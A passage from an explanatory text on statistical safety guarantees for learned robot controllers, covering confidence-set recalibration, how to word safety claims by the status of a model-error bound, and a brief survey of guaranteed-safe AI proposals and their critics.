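If the mismatch persists, designers can retrain the features on the new data. This invalidates the earlier confidence set, because each weight now multiplies a different function. They then have to choose a new prior, check its calibration, and recompute the set from stored observations with the new features.

Designers also can't use the same observations for both training and the confidence set without a new proof. The theorem on confidence sets requires that the features at each step don't depend on later noise, and features trained on the whole record do. The simplest solution is to train on one part of the data and compute the confidence set from another. A conformal margin likewise needs new held-out data. Each new confidence set also adds a chance of failure, and designers can keep the total below $\delta$ by allowing $\delta/2$ for the first feature map,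 $\delta/4$ for the second, and so on.

### How to word a safety claim

The evidence for $\Delta$ determines what designers can claim. For a controller with an allowed failure probability of 10%, suitable wordings would be:

| Status of $\Delta$ | Claim |
|---|---|
| Assumed | If the features match every payload's dynamics to within 1 mm/s at all allowed states and inputs, and the other assumptions hold, the probability of any violation in a deployment is at most 10%. |
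| Estimated from samples and a slope limit | The same claim, with the slope limit as an additional condition and the confidence in that limit stated. |
| Replaced by a conformal margin | With 95% confidence, at least 90% of runs stay within the error margin, if payloads, tasks and controller are as in calibration. |
| Unknown | The robot broke no constraint in 50 independent test runs, so with 95% confidence the violation rate under test conditions is below 6%. |

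The 10% in the first claim doesn't include the chance that the assumption is false. If the designers think there is a 20% chance of that, the overall probability of a violation could be as high as $0.2+0.8\times0.1=28\%$. Repeating the deployment doesn't average out this risk, because if a hundred robots rely on the same estimate of $\Delta$ and it is too low, all hundred lose their guarantee.

### Guaranteed safe AI

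*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes guarantees of the same conditional form for AI systems in general. It calls for three components: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification. The proof is relative to the world model, so an unmodeled effect can invalidate it, just as a gap in the features can invalidate a robot's tube.

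Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world are only as good as the available models and measurements, which are far from good enough for complex systems such as the human body. A world model can include uncertainty, much as a planner can add $\Delta$ to the disturbance, but someone still has to justify the size of that uncertainty.

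In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop tools for this approach. The same year, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which bounds the probability of harm using many hypotheses about the world rather than a single model. It bases the bound on cautious hypotheses that remain plausible given the data. The bounds again assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is among those considered.
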